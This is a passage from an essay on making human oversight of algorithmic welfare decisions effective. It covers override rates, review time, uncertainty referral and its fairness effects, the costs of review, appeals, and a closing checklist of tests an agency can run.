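Even when the law and the software both allow a different answer, staff have to be able to find it. Michigan's experience suggests that involving a person is not enough to ensure this. Its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. When the agency later reviewed about 63,000 accusations, it found that roughly 85% of those the software had made alone were wrong, but so were 44% of those with some human involvement. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole gap.

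Staff first need the authority to overrule the tool without being penalized for it. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the computer's choice, but did so in about 0.6% of cases. The digital rights group Panoptykon, which investigated the system, pointed to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. A low override rate could also mean that the tool is usually right, so the figure alone proves little. But an agency that questions staff only when they depart from the tool discourages them from doing so.

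The time reviewers spend on each case is easier to measure. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims picked out by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have opened most of the patients' files, so their medical training could have made little difference to the decisions.

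Time to review a case helps only if the reviewer has information besides the score. Staff in Allegheny County could correct wrong scores because they could check them against the call and the county's records. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) offers similar evidence from American bail decisions. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and they appeared to make more use of relevant information that it lacked.

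Bail judges and benefits officials do different work, but the finding is a reason not to assume that all staff override equally well. An agency could have a few people whose overrides are excellent and many whose overrides do harm, and an average across all staff would not show either group.

Staff also need to know where the tool goes wrong, which a general course on AI is unlikely to teach them. Knowing that a model has no record of work done abroad, for example, would help an employment adviser much more than knowing that it is 90% accurate. This knowledge goes out of date when the model changes. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, showed that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make people's decisions worse if the new model makes mistakes where they had learned to trust the old one. Estonia's fund retrains its jobseeker model every three months,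 so its counsellors would need to hear about any change in its errors as well as in its overall accuracy.

Recording reasons can help, because people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors if they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Asking staff for a one-sentence reason both when they agree with the system and when they override it would also stop agreement from being the easier choice, though they might soon paste in the same sentence each time. Recording reasons also doesn't prevent prejudice. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason when they overrode the default, and racial gaps in bail still grew.

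Somebody therefore has to count overrides by group, separating those that help applicants from those that harm them. For European agencies, the new permission to use sensitive data should make this easier. The regulation mentions bias caused by the actions of the organisation using a system, which suggests that lawmakers were concerned with more than the model's errors. An agency would still need legal advice on whether the permission covers checks on staff.

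The last condition is that officials get feedback on their decisions. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert judgement, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuition only where there are regular patterns and they have the chance to learn them, usually through prompt and clear feedback. Welfare staff rarely get such feedback unless the agency supplies it, for instance by sending a second assessor to a random sample of applicants and showing officials how their decisions compared.

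### Deciding first

Changing when officials see an AI's score can reduce its influence on their judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people, comparing ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that made people think before relying on it. One design asked for a decision before showing the advice, one made people wait for it, and one showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced people's tendency to follow bad advice, compared with the explanations, but did not eliminate it.

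People tended to like the most effective designs least. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so in an agency the designs could mainly improve the work of staff who were already careful.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to give a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In a care scheme, deciding first would suit officials who are good at the task and whose mistakes differ from the tool's. Weaker officials could stick with their wrong judgments as well as their right ones, unless someone else settles their disagreements with the tool.

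### Sending uncertain cases to staff

Concentrating human effort on cases where the tool is unsure takes less work than having officials judge every case first. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two versions of this approach. In "selective abstention", the software withholds an uncertain prediction and the official decides without it. In "selective friction", the official sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain, which is meant to slow them down.

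Either version needs a measure of uncertainty. The paper uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. If an agency sets the threshold at 0.72, the software treats every estimate between about 20% and 80% as uncertain.

That rule does not mention ethnicity, sex or age, but it can affect groups very differently. A tool's predictions are often less certain for people from groups with few past cases or patchy records. Its probabilities may also be reliable for the whole population but unreliable for a minority, in which case some of the "uncertainty" is a fault that the designers could correct.

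Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a grant, and the tool classes 150 cases in Group A and 400 in Group B as uncertain. It decides the other cases and gets 4% of them wrong. It would get 30% of the uncertain cases wrong if it decided those too.

| Who decides the uncertain cases | Wrong decisions in Group A | Wrong decisions in Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 79 | 144 | 65 |
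| Staff who get 20% wrong | 64 | 104 | 40 |
| Staff who get 40% wrong | 94 | 184 | 90 |

Referral helps both groups and narrows the gap if staff are better than the tool at these hard cases, but harms both groups and widens the gap if they are worse. Either way, people in Group B are nearly three times as likely to end up in the slower queue, where the answer depends more on which official they get.

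Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can be unlawful indirect discrimination in Britain. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim. But an organisation that withholds predictions would have to explain why it did not recalibrate the model, use different thresholds for different groups, or show the prediction with a warning instead.

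They consider the warning easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process and the official loses no information. But suppose the tool recommends a higher level of care for Mrs Walsh and flags the result as uncertain. A strict official might treat the flag as permission to cut the award. If officials do this more often to one group, the warning makes the tool's results less fair. Sargeant and colleagues cite the study of overrides by Angelova and her co-authors to show that this worry is realistic. They describe the study as evidence about lenders, but it concerned bail judges.

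An agency could reduce the danger by letting one official raise an uncertain award but requiring two to lower it. That would cost money, and some people would get more than they need. The agency would also have to keep the flags fairly rare, since staff who see one on every other file will stop noticing them.

*Unequal Uncertainty* makes a legal argument about invented lending and sentencing cases, and does not show that yellow flags improve welfare decisions. Neither version deals with errors that a tool makes with high confidence. There is no particular reason to think the American health model's cost predictions were uncertain for the Black patients whose needs it underestimated, so a rule based on uncertainty could have left most of their scores unchanged.

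### What review costs

A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 applications a year. Without software, officials spend 30 minutes on each. The agency buys a tool for €700,000 a year and has to decide how long a person should spend reviewing the tool's results. An hour of an official's time costs €40, and each official has 1,500 hours a year for casework.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Full-time officials | Staff cost | Saving after paying for the tool |
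|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, 30 minutes a case | 50,000 | 33 | €2.00 million | – |
| Tool, 2 minutes of review | 3,333 | 2 | €0.13 million | €1.17 million |
| Tool, 20 minutes of review | 33,333 | 22 | €1.33 million | −€0.03 million |
| Tool, 20 minutes for refusals and a sample | 7,200 | 5 | €0.29 million | €1.01 million |

If an official spends two minutes reviewing each case, the tool saves more than half the original staff cost. In that time the official can check that the name matches and no box is empty, but would struggle to find the mention of burnt pans in an assessor's notes. Twenty minutes would be enough to read the file properly, but the tool would then save nothing.

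An agency that justified buying an AI system by the savings has usually also decided, intentionally or not, how careful the human review will be. If the agency then cuts 31 posts, it cannot easily return to longer reviews when it finds that the short ones miss problems.

The extra 18 minutes cost €1.2 million a year, which may still be worth paying. If they corrected 3,000 more wrong decisions, each correction would cost €400, less than many people would lose from a single month without a benefit. If they corrected only 300, each would cost €4,000, and the agency might do more good by spending the money on a better tool. Because the agency pays for review but applicants bear most of the financial losses from errors, a finance director may overlook those losses.

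The bottom row of the table is a compromise. It assumes that the tool recommends refusing 20,000 applications, and that officials review all of these and a random 2% of the rest. This preserves most of the savings and has officials check the cases where a mistake would leave someone with nothing. However, they would miss most awards that are too low, because these count as approvals and would be reviewed only if they fell into the random sample. The sample might be enough to reveal that the tool underpays a group, but it would not help most of the people in that group.

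### Appeals, and the people who don't make them

Appeals seem cheaper, because the agency pays for a careful second review only when somebody asks for one. People who appeal can also provide facts that no reviewer inside the agency had. But appeals correct mistakes only for the people who file them.

*The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), by the legal scholars Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday, examines why homeless people in England who had been refused housing did not ask for a review. Some did not know they could. Others doubted that the council would treat them fairly, thought the rules left no room for a different answer, or were worn out by the application. Better letters might help those who did not know, but would do little for people who were exhausted or did not trust the council.

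Software can make it harder for people to answer an accusation. In Michigan, the unemployment agency sent questions about suspected fraud to online accounts that many people had stopped checking after they returned to work. They could miss the chance to reply without knowing they had been accused.

Appeals can create a disparity where the tool had none if one group appeals less often than another. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. In Group A, 40 people appeal, and in Group B, 20 do, perhaps because fewer people in Group B speak the language well. If three quarters of the appeals succeed, 70 people in Group A and 85 in Group B remain wrongly refused. An agency that used successful appeals to improve its tool would make the disparity worse, because it would learn about twice as many mistakes affecting Group A.

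Two changes would make appeals less dependent on persistence. When an appeal succeeds because of a fault in the tool, the agency can search for other cases affected by the same fault and correct them too. It can also keep paying people until their appeals are decided. The United States Supreme Court required something close to this in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which held that a state must offer a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, since that person might have nothing to live on while waiting. Continuing payments costs money when the appeal fails, and does not help new applicants, who have no payments to continue.

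Organisations can also act for people who never complain. The amended AI Act lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain an AI system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. Once the documents exist, they could reveal a pattern that no single appeal would.

### Tests before claiming human control

Green would have agencies prove that oversight works before they use a tool. Much of the proof could come from fairly ordinary checks, which an agency could repeat every year and after each major update:

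1. Enter invented cases that call for every outcome the law allows, and see whether staff can record each one. A jobseeker who missed the morning appointment and came in the afternoon would have exposed the Australian error in April 2022. If the software blocks a lawful outcome, the agency has automated that part of the decision.
2. Mix files with deliberately wrong results into staff's normal work, and intercept them before they affect anyone. Staff should correct enough of the wrong results, and leave enough of the right ones alone, to do better than the tool would by itself. They should do so for each group.
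3. Ask experienced officials how long it takes to read a file properly, then compare that with the time staff actually spend. A median of two minutes on a twenty-minute file is a fail, even if every form has a signature.
4. Check whether staff who override often get worse appraisals, miss their targets or face more questions than colleagues who always agree.
5. Publish how often staff override the tool in each direction and for each group, along with the results of a random sample that independent assessors have checked.
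6. Pick a fault that frontline staff reported and follow it. Somebody with the power to change the tool should have looked at it, and should be able to say what they did and when.
7. Telephone a random sample of people whom the agency refused, including those who did not appeal. They should be able to say why they were refused and what they could do about it.
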